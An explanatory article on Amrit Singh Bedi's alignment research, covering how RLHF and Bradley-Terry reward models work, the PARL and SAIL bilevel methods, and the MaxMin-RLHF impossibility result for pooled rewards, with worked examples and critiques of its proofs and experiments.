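# Amrit Singh Bedi on pluralistic alignment and the limits of single-reward RLHF

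## Who is Amrit Singh Bedi, and how is a language model trained on human preferences?

Amrit Singh Bedi is a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida (UCF) who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Much of his recent work, all of it with co-authors, concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a language model. In MaxMin-RLHF (2024), he and seven co-authors argue that a single reward model cannot represent the preferences of people who disagree. The paper is part of the debate on pluralistic alignment, or how to design AI systems that reflect people's differing values and preferences instead of one average.

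Bedi earned his doctorate in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur. According to UCF, he was a research associate at the US Army Research Laboratory from 2019 to 2022 and a research assistant professor at the University of Maryland, College Park, before he moved to Florida, where he leads the SafeRR AI Lab. Bedi says the lab studies post-training, when developers adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and deployment, when people use it. He also holds an adjunct post at Maryland from 2026 to 2029.

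Bedi came to alignment fairly late. For 2022 Bedi lists papers on outdoor robot navigation and on dividing tasks among robots, along with army grants for teams of ground vehicles. A robot that learns by reinforcement learning tries actions and repeats those that earn reward, so somebody has to write the reward function, and if it is badly written the robot learns the wrong behaviour. Also in 2022, Bedi and colleagues published an algorithm for bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. Choosing a reward is a bilevel problem because the designer picks the reward and the robot then learns to earn as much of it as it can. In 2023, PARL combined bilevel optimisation with reinforcement learning. MaxMin-RLHF, SAIL and Transfer Q* (a method for steering a model while it writes) extended this work to language models in 2024.

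### How RLHF works

RLHF has three steps. First, developers take a model that can continue any text and train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the reference model. Next, they have it write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model gives any answer a score meant to measure how much people would like it. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score well. Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions.

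A choice is not a number, so the reward model needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts; adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

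L(r) = − average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all the comparisons. In the last step the quantity to maximise is

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over answers y that the policy π writes, and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts away. Developers add this KL penalty because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy free to go anywhere tends to find odd ones that the reward model overrates. The number β sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, take as the target of preference training:

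π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a hundred people with the same taste compare answers A and B. The answers are fairly close, so 80 people choose A and 20 choose B. The loss is lowest when the Bradley-Terry probability of A is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. If all hundred had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and no finite gap would fit best. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A by four. If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the trained policy therefore writes A 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds rise sixteenfold and A's share reaches 94%; with β = 2, the odds double and the share is 67%. If the reference model instead wrote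 A only 10% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise A's share to only 31%.

This works because the hundred people share the same preferences and their choices differ only by chance. The same 80–20 split could also come from 80 people who always want A and 20 who always want B. The fitted gap would still be 1.39, and the objection in MaxMin-RLHF starts from this fact.

### PARL and the data that a policy produces

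The training described so far uses a fixed set of comparisons. In robotics, and in many later systems, engineers instead repeat a loop in which they train a policy on the current reward, show people clips of its behaviour, and refit the reward to their choices. In *PARL* (2023), presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues criticise how this refitting is done. The policy depends on the reward, and the clips come from the policy, so changing the reward also changes the data used to judge it. Standard RLHF fits the reward as if the clips would be the same whatever the reward.

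To address this, they write the loop as two nested problems. The reward function has parameters ν, and the policy has parameters θ.

- Upper level (reward design): choose ν to maximise the average log-probability that the reward model gives to people's choices, over pairs of clips from the policy θ(ν).
- Lower level (policy training): θ(ν) is the policy that collects the most reward under the reward function ν.

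The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with the reward of a clip equal to the sum of the rewards along it, but the gradient, the direction in which to move ν, is different. Ordinary reward fitting treats the clips as fixed and measures how the log-probability of the choices changes as ν moves. The gradient in PARL has an extra term that measures how the clips change too. Changing the reward slightly also changes the policy trained on it, which makes some clips more likely and others less. The extra term weights each of these shifts by how well the reward model predicts the choice on those clips.

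Computing this requires knowing how the trained policy responds to the reward. The lower-level gradient is zero at the best policy, and Chakraborty and colleagues differentiate that condition with respect to ν. The resulting formula contains the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to θ. For a policy with d parameters, that matrix has d² entries.

Standard RLHF loses nothing in the long run by leaving the term out, provided the reward model is flexible enough to express people's true reward and the comparisons cover the behaviour that matters. A person's choice depends on the two clips and not on where they came from, so the ordinary loss is lowest at the true reward gaps whichever policy produced the pairs. Leaving the term out can do harm when comparisons are few or the reward model is too crude. Including it also has a drawback, because the upper level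 measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much they like what they see. In the example above, the best possible score is −0.50 per comparison. Two equally good answers would score −0.69, and a pair with an obvious winner would score close to 0. A designer who follows the full gradient therefore has some reason to favour rewards under which the policy produces pairs with an obvious winner.

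The case for PARL rests a good deal on its experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm, A-PARL, on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Simulated teachers, rather than people, compared clips using the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added. The baselines were PEBBLE, an established method for learning from preferences, and PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds data augmentation and machine-made labels. A-PARL came close to the performance of a robot trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples to get there. After half a million training steps, it could open the door and PEBBLE still could not.

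These results are good, but the 63% is a best case. Chakraborty and colleagues gave SURF only limited augmentation, and they write that more would improve it significantly. They also used first-order approximations, so their robot experiments did not test the full formula with its inverse matrix.

The paper guarantees that after T rounds of reward updates, the average squared length of the upper-level gradient is at most a constant divided by T, written O(1/T). A gradient of zero means that small changes to the reward bring no improvement, but such a stationary point can be far from the best reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, which in practice an engineer could only estimate from samples, so the bound covers the number of update rounds but not how many clips or comparisons they take. It also assumes that each reward has a unique best policy and that the lower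 level satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the lower-level gradient is zero only at the best policy, so training cannot get stuck before reaching it.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), including Bedi, avoided second derivatives in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* and proved a bound on the order of 1/ε³ for the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient down to ε. They still assumed the PL condition. In November 2026, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) showed in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* that the condition can fail even for smooth, well-behaved policies. They reached 1/ε² without it, but assumed a particular network design and conditions on where training starts.

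### SAIL and language models

An inverse matrix of second derivatives is out of the question for a model with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, again with Bedi as a co-author, found a way round it that depends on the KL penalty. With the penalty in place the lower level has the exact solution given earlier, and one can read that solution backwards:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

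A policy thus reveals the reward for which it is optimal. Take the policy in the example that writes A 80% of the time, up from 50%. With β = 1 its implied reward gap is log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5), which is 1.39 again. Rafailov and colleagues had used this identity in 2023 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Ding and colleagues put it into the upper level of the two-level problem. The reward drops out, the constant cancels, and a single objective remains: over pairs that the policy itself writes, maximise the average of

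log σ(β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]).

One part of its gradient is the same as in DPO. The other part comes from PARL's extra term and makes the policy more likely to generate pairs on which this quantity is high. Ding and colleagues welcome this because it encourages diverse answers and therefore exploration. It is also the preference for lopsided pairs described above, though here the KL penalty limits it. Neither part requires second derivatives.

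This is online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it learns, whereas offline training uses a fixed set. Ding and colleagues wanted to judge the new answers without going back to people each time, so they tried three methods. In DDP the model relabels answers already in the dataset, in DPP it writes new answers and labels them itself, and in DPR it writes new answers and a separate reward model labels them. They measured win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one the dataset marks as better. On a model with half a billion parameters, DPP raised the win rate by 11.6% over DPO and took 86% more training time. DPR raised it by 11.4% and took 189% more time, and DDP raised it by 3.9% and took 12% more.

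Ding and colleagues then used two larger models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), and added MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 Turbo gives marks out of ten for answers to 80 conversation questions.

| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
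| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

The two variants that generate new answers clearly beat DPO on win rate, but by much less, or not at all, on MT-Bench. With Llama-3, DDP has a lower win rate than DPO. Ding and colleagues left out iterative DPO, which has the model generate fresh answers between rounds, and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF, because both take too much computing time. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether a gain over plain DPO comes from the fresh answers or from the new gradient term. They also acknowledge that they test no model above 8 billion parameters and assume the Bradley-Terry model.

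When other researchers re-tested SAIL, they found a smaller advantage over DPO. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that SAIL lacked a convergence analysis and supplied one in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. For a simple class of policies, they could guarantee that the objective has a single well-shaped peak only close to the starting model. To address this, they added a second KL penalty with the two models in reverse order. In their own runs on Llama-3, DPO had a win rate of 22%, plain SAIL 23%, and the version with the extra penalty 34%. On a small Qwen model with safety data, the figures were 26%, 29% and 43%. Plain SAIL's advantage over DPO was therefore one to three points, compared with eleven in the SAIL paper, though the set-ups differ.

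### Online training in 2025 and 2026

The broader idea of training a model on judgments of its own current answers has worked very well. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the ordinary DPO loss and varied how often the copy that writes the answers received the latest weights. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% with an update every ten steps, and 83.1% with an update at every step. With GPT-4o, a stricter judge, the win rate was 38.3% for offline DPO and 60.1% for the fully online version. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, did about as well as online DPO.

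None of those runs used a correction like those in PARL or SAIL. Kim and colleagues explain the success of plain online DPO by arguing that each round moves the policy nearer the target, which makes its next answers more informative about the region that matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model and a simple class of policies, they prove that an offline learner can need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of the target, while the online learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Their online learner reaches the target without accounting for its own influence on the data. This weakens PARL's stronger claim, that the standard objective is incorrect, but leaves open its weaker claim, that accounting for this influence reduces the number of samples needed.

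By 2026 online preference training was one stage among several. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe systems that combine fixed datasets, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and learning from stronger models. At the online stage, an AI model often judges the responses. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting, and in the Meta experiments on instruction following a single reward model ranked every pair. Human choices entered that process only when the reward model's makers fitted it, and later training could not recover any disagreement they had averaged away.

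## Why does a single reward model fail people who disagree?

If some people prefer answer A and others prefer answer B, no single difference in reward between the two answers fits them all. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) formalized this in a theorem they call an impossibility result. It sets a minimum on how much a group loses when developers train a model on everyone's pooled choices.

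### The theorem

The theorem assumes that raters fall into groups that the dataset does not record. Group u supplies a share η(u) of the choices, and p_u is the probability that one of its members prefers answer A to answer B. In Definition 1, Chakraborty and colleagues define the diversity of two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability distributions. Because a comparison has only two outcomes, the diversity of groups i and j is |p_i − p_j|. It is 0 if the groups prefer A with the same probability and 1 if they always choose opposite answers.

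Developers fit the reward model without group labels, so it learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences:

p* = sum over groups of η(u) · p_u.

Lemma 1 turns differences in preference into differences between reward models. It assumes that each answer has a list of numerical features and that its reward is the sum of those features multiplied by a list of weights, φ. If φ* reproduces the pooled preferences and φ_u reproduces those of group u, then

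‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D.

D is the maximum length of a feature vector. The factor 1 − η(u) is everyone else's share of the choices, so the bound rises as group u gets smaller. The number ε measures how unusual group u is. It equals the distance between u and some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group except u.

The proof first shows that the pooled preference lies at least ε(1 − η(u)) away from the group's own. This follows from the triangle inequality and because the distance from an average to j is at most the average distance from its groups to j. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a change in the weights changes a choice probability by at most 4D times as much, so preferences that far apart need weights that differ by at least the bound.

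Theorem 1 extends this to the policy. Let F_u(π) be the average reward of policy π, scored by group u's own reward model, minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π_RLHF), where π_u is the best policy for group u alone and π_RLHF is the best policy for the pooled reward. The theorem gives

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] · ε(1 − η(u)) / D².

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it is large when any change in the weights clearly changes the rewards. β is the strength of the KL penalty, and L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policies give to any answer.

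### An example with two answers

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer B to A with probability 0.9. The pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.05. Separate reward models would give a gap of 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. The pooled preference is 0.16 from the majority's and 0.64 from the minority's. These distances equal ε(1 − η(u)), where ε = 0.8 is the difference between the two groups' preferences and η(u) is each group's share of the raters.

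If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the policy trained with β = 1 writes A 74% of the time, so the minority gets its preferred answer about a quarter of the time. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is weaker and the policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time, even though the preference for A is only three to one. The minority's alignment gap rises from 1.16 to 2.20, while the majority's falls from 0.10 to almost nothing.

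Theorem 1 can show that a loss exists, but its lower bound is a poor guide to the size of that loss. If A has the single feature +1 and B has −1, Lemma 1 puts the minority's weight at least 0.16 from the pooled weight, while the actual distance is 1.62. For β = 1, Theorem 1 guarantees an alignment gap of at least 0.002, while the actual gap is 1.16.

### Experiments with one reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested single-reward RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. In 80% of the preference data, the preferred review was the one a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. After training, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the 20% minority wanted.

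This is a slightly odd test of the theorem because the two groups do not contradict each other. The majority does not care about length, the minority does not care about tone, and a review can be both positive and short. Given two equally positive reviews, people in the pooled data should still choose the shorter one about 60% of the time, because half of the majority's choices and all of the minority's would go to it. So averaging alone does not explain why the model did not learn to favour brevity. Errors in the reward model or in the reinforcement learning step probably contributed.

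In the second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the reward model directly, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

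| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing, which would score 0.5. Most of the drop in minority accuracy occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. The majority's accuracy rises by only about five points from the first row to the last. The total is the unweighted average of the two groups' scores. Weighted by the groups' actual sizes, accuracy at 10:1 would be 0.689, about the same as at 1:1. A developer who looked only at that weighted figure would not notice the drop in accuracy for the minority.

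This is good evidence that a pooled reward model can quickly fail a minority. But it comes from simulated raters with deliberately opposed instructions, so it doesn't show how often real raters differ this much.

### Does the proof hold?

Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding a bug in an earlier proof of Lemma 1. The proof of Theorem 1 in Appendix E still contains a mistake. Near the end, it bounds the alignment gap by a constant times ‖φ* − φ_u‖² and then substitutes Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma's bound gives ε²(1 − η(u))² / 16D², but the paper has ε(1 − η(u)) / 16D², which squares only the denominator. Since ε(1 − η(u)) is less than 1, the printed bound is stronger than the proof supports.

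The printed bound is also false in some cases. Suppose two groups of equal size prefer A with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, with the same features, reference model and β = 1 as in the example above. The pooled policy writes each answer half the time, and each group's alignment gap is 0.00005. Under the printed bound, it should be at least 0.00008. As disagreement becomes small, the true gap shrinks in proportion to the square of the disagreement, but the printed bound shrinks only in proportion to the disagreement itself, so the bound eventually exceeds the gap. Restoring the square removes this contradiction. The appendix also fails to square L, and one step drops the normalising terms that make each policy's probabilities sum to one.

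The main conclusion does not depend on these details, because there is an exact formula for the gap. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) includes a short proof that, for any policy π,

alignment gap = β · KL(π ‖ π_u).

The figures of 1.16 and 0.10 in the example come from this formula. It implies that a group loses something whenever it gets a policy other than its own best one. The formula needs no features or eigenvalues. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends it to sequences of decisions, where the divergences at each step add up.

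But the formula applies to every policy, however developers trained it. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can have a zero gap for both. In the example, a policy that writes A and B equally often leaves each group with a gap of 0.51. Max-min training, the remedy Chakraborty and colleagues propose, also produces one policy for everyone, so it too must leave a gap for somebody. Much of the impossibility therefore comes from giving everyone the same policy. Pooling the rewards affects how the loss is divided, and in the example puts nearly all of it on the minority.

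The theorem is narrower than others' citations of it suggest. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of RLHF, cites it as a proof that a single scalar reward model cannot capture diverse preferences. That claim is true, but the theorem measures the loss relative to a separate policy for each group.

Lemma 1 also covers fewer people than the word "minority" suggests. The proof picks out the minority by its distance from the other groups, whatever its size. Suppose three equal groups prefer A with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The pooled preference is 0.5, which matches the middle group's, and the lemma gives no bound for that group. The lemma can also miss a group that loses. If we split the 20% minority in the earlier example into two identical halves, neither half is farther from the majority than the other, so ε is zero for both and the bound disappears even though their loss is the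 same.

### Averages that no reward model fits

A more basic problem is the assumption that some reward model reproduces the averaged preferences exactly. This is always true for two answers, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it can be false for three, even if every group fits the Bradley-Terry model.

Adding a third answer, C, to the example shows why. The majority prefers B to C with probability 0.9, and the minority prefers C to B with probability 0.9. The pooled preference is then 0.74 for A over B and 0.74 for B over C. A Bradley-Terry model with those two values must give A over C a probability of 0.89, because reward gaps add up, but averaging the two groups' preferences gives 0.79. No set of three rewards matches all three pooled probabilities, so the weights φ* in Lemma 1 do not exist in the sense that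 the proof requires.

Pooled preferences can even run in a circle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which people prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability two thirds. A reward model cannot rank three answers in a circle. They also show that a more detailed representation of the answers lets the reward model distinguish answers it had treated as the same, but can also expose more circles. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

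So Lemma 1's bound does not hold in general. Still, one reward model cannot match two groups that have different reward gaps for the same pair of answers.

### What a pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and can give every answer any score. The Borda score comes from the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here, it is the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative from the comparison data.

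Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the loss is at its minimum, changing the reward of any one answer cannot reduce it. So for each answer, the average chance of winning predicted by the reward model equals the actual average, which is the Borda score. The predicted chance rises with the reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The proof does not require the pooled preferences to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

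When there are only two answers, the one people choose more often gets the higher reward, and a minority's strong feelings have little effect. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one answer, giving it a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, while the remaining 10% find it offensive and give it a reward of −10. The average reward favours the other answer, but the offensive one still wins 56% of comparisons. In a similar case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions assistant learns from mostly well-off students to say less about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. This change helps most users a little but harms poorer users a lot.

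With more than two answers, single-reward RLHF does not always side with the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Against a random alternative, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 70%, so the reward model puts B first, even though 60% of people prefer A to either of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules, though here it helps the minority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over polarising ones.

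A single reward model can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put the third of the four options first, although each group ranked that option second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. This is awkward for a reward model because the mix of answers in a dataset depends on the developers, and collecting more data does not remove the effect.

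Real reward models must also score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues explain that a linear reward, the kind Chakraborty and colleagues assume, can rank answer B above answer A when fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, even if every person prefers A. This happens because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) developed a method that penalises such errors. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, it reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% compared with an ordinary linear reward model.

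Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers cannot, in general, correct the pooled reward afterwards, for example by converting it to the average of everyone's rewards, because anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information. In the two-answer example, the average reward gap is 1.32, but a population in which everybody has a gap of 1.05 would produce the same 74–26 split. More anonymous comparisons would not distinguish the two populations, but knowing which choices came from the same person can. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people are present and in what proportions.

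## Does MaxMin-RLHF serve minority groups better?

If no single policy can suit every group, a developer has to decide who bears the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt the egalitarian rule, which they take from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice: make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

(lowest average of r_u(y) for any group u) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

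where r_u is a reward model fitted to group u alone and the average runs over answers y that π writes.

### The algorithm

The developer first has to find the groups. The dataset need not record them, but it must record which choices came from the same rater. The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps until the result settles:

1. Put each rater in the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
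2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now in its group.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when some of the information, here the group labels, is missing. The developer then trains the policy by repeating two more steps:

3. Work out each group's average reward for the answers the policy currently writes, and find the group with the lowest.
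4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

In the earlier example with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the reward gap between A and B is 2.20 in the majority's model and −2.20 in the minority's. If a rater compares A and B five times and picks B four times, those choices are 729 times as probable under the minority's model as under the majority's. Assigning raters to groups from a single comparison would put one in ten in the wrong group, and Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is too few for any egalitarian method.

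Centring each group's rewards on zero makes A worth 1.10 to the majority and −1.10 to the minority, and B the reverse. If the policy writes A 60% of the time, the majority's average reward is 0.22 and the minority's is −0.22, so the next update favours B. Once A falls below 50%, the majority becomes the worse-off group and the updates favour A. The policy settles at writing A and B equally often.

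Compared with single-reward RLHF at β = 1, MaxMin-RLHF lowers the minority's alignment gap from 1.16 to 0.51 and raises the majority's from 0.10 to 0.51. The average gap per person rises from 0.31 to 0.51. Group size does not affect this result, so a minority of 1% would get the same even split. A minority that preferred B only 55% of the time would also get it.

### Experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first repeated their GPT-2 film-review test using MaxMin-RLHF. The resulting reviews were both positive and short, but the two groups' preferences did not conflict in that test.

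For the larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 simulate three pairs of opposed groups. The first was the elementary-school and PhD pair from their reward-model test. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. In the third, one group wanted friendly, funny answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, so a balanced training set had 60 users. EM put every user in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, judging by each group's preferences.

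| Win rate over Tulu2-7B | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The fair comparison for MaxMin-RLHF is with the single reward trained on balanced data, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their group reward models to evenly split users and give no other ratio for the MaxMin results. In that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF leads for all six groups, by 8 points for the expert group and by 1 to 3 points for the others. Chakraborty and colleagues instead stress the contrast with models trained on skewed data, shown in the last row, where the second group in each pair is the minority. MaxMin-RLHF beats that row by 10 to 15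 points for the minority.

Leads of this size could easily be chance. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. Some of the percentages are impossible with exactly 50 judgments, so the true count must have varied. The data ratio also cannot explain the variation in the single-reward results, where the expert group's win rate is 44% at 2:1, 48% at 6:1 and 45% at 10:1. Averaged over the second group in each pair, MaxMin-RLHF leads the 10:1 model by 12 points and the balanced one by 4, with a standard error of roughly 6.

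The Tulu2-7B results are fair evidence that skewed data harms a minority under a single reward, but weak evidence that MaxMin-RLHF does better on the same data. They also do not test MaxMin-RLHF on a small group.

### When the minority is small

A drawback of fitting a separate reward model for each group is that a small group supplies little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell from 20% to 1%. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%, the figure Chakraborty and colleagues had used. The error in a fitted reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a 1% minority supplies 100 comparisons out of 10,000, the error in its reward model will be about ten times what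 the full dataset would give.

To address this, they let the groups share part of the reward model. A shared layer, fitted to everyone's choices, scores each answer on a few traits. Each group's reward is a weighted average of those scores, with its own weights. If both groups care about brevity, for example, the majority's data helps the model learn to recognise a brief answer, so the model needs the minority's data only to learn how much brevity matters to the minority. Policy training still uses the max-min objective.

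Mukherjee and colleagues claim to prove that with this design, the error for every group shrinks with the total number of comparisons. That can't be right as stated, since it would give an accurate reward model to a group that had made only one choice. The proof adds up the errors over all the comparisons as if every group had the same error. Although the traits can be learned from everyone's data, each group's weights can be learned only from its own. The design therefore has a smaller advantage than claimed, which is that a minority has to supply enough data to learn a handful of weights instead of one for every feature.

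In the main film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mostly positive but also short. When the minority was 1%, its average score was 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF, 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.81 under a policy trained on the true rewards. When the minority was 20%, its average score was 0.67 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.72 under SharedRep-RLHF. The majority's average score was also higher under SharedRep-RLHF.

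The results on school math problems were more mixed. The majority mainly wanted brief solutions, and the minority mainly wanted solutions built around guiding questions. The win rate here is the share of problems on which the policy earned a higher minority reward than a max-min policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority share of data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
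| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The abstract's gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-point difference at a minority share of 5%. A bad training run may partly explain that difference, because MaxMin-RLHF did much better with a fifth as much minority data. MaxMin-RLHF beat SharedRep-RLHF at shares of 15% and 20%, perhaps because separate models, given enough data, can fit preferences that the shared traits miss. In a third test, on dialogue, the majority had the lower reward, and the minority's win rates under the two methods were within two points of each other.

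The objection to MaxMin-RLHF is sound, and the remedy seems to help when a minority is very small and shares some tastes with the majority. All these tests used simulated preferences and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues also assumed that the developer already knows each rater's group. Without that knowledge, EM would have to find a minority of five or six people among 60 raters split 10:1.

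### Which group is worst off?

The max-min objective has a second problem that more data would not solve. It compares one group's average reward with another's, but people's choices reveal only the differences between rewards within each group.

Suppose we add 3 to both of the minority's rewards in the 80/20 example, making them 1.90 for A and 4.10 for B. The gap is still −2.20, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the minority's average reward is now higher than the majority's whatever the policy writes. The algorithm therefore trains only for the majority, as the worst-off group, and at β = 1 the policy writes A 90% of the time. Single-reward RLHF would write A 74% of the time, so MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect the minority, gives it its preferred response, B, less often. If we added only 1, the policy would write A 73% of the time, and if we subtracted 3, it would write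 A 10% of the time.

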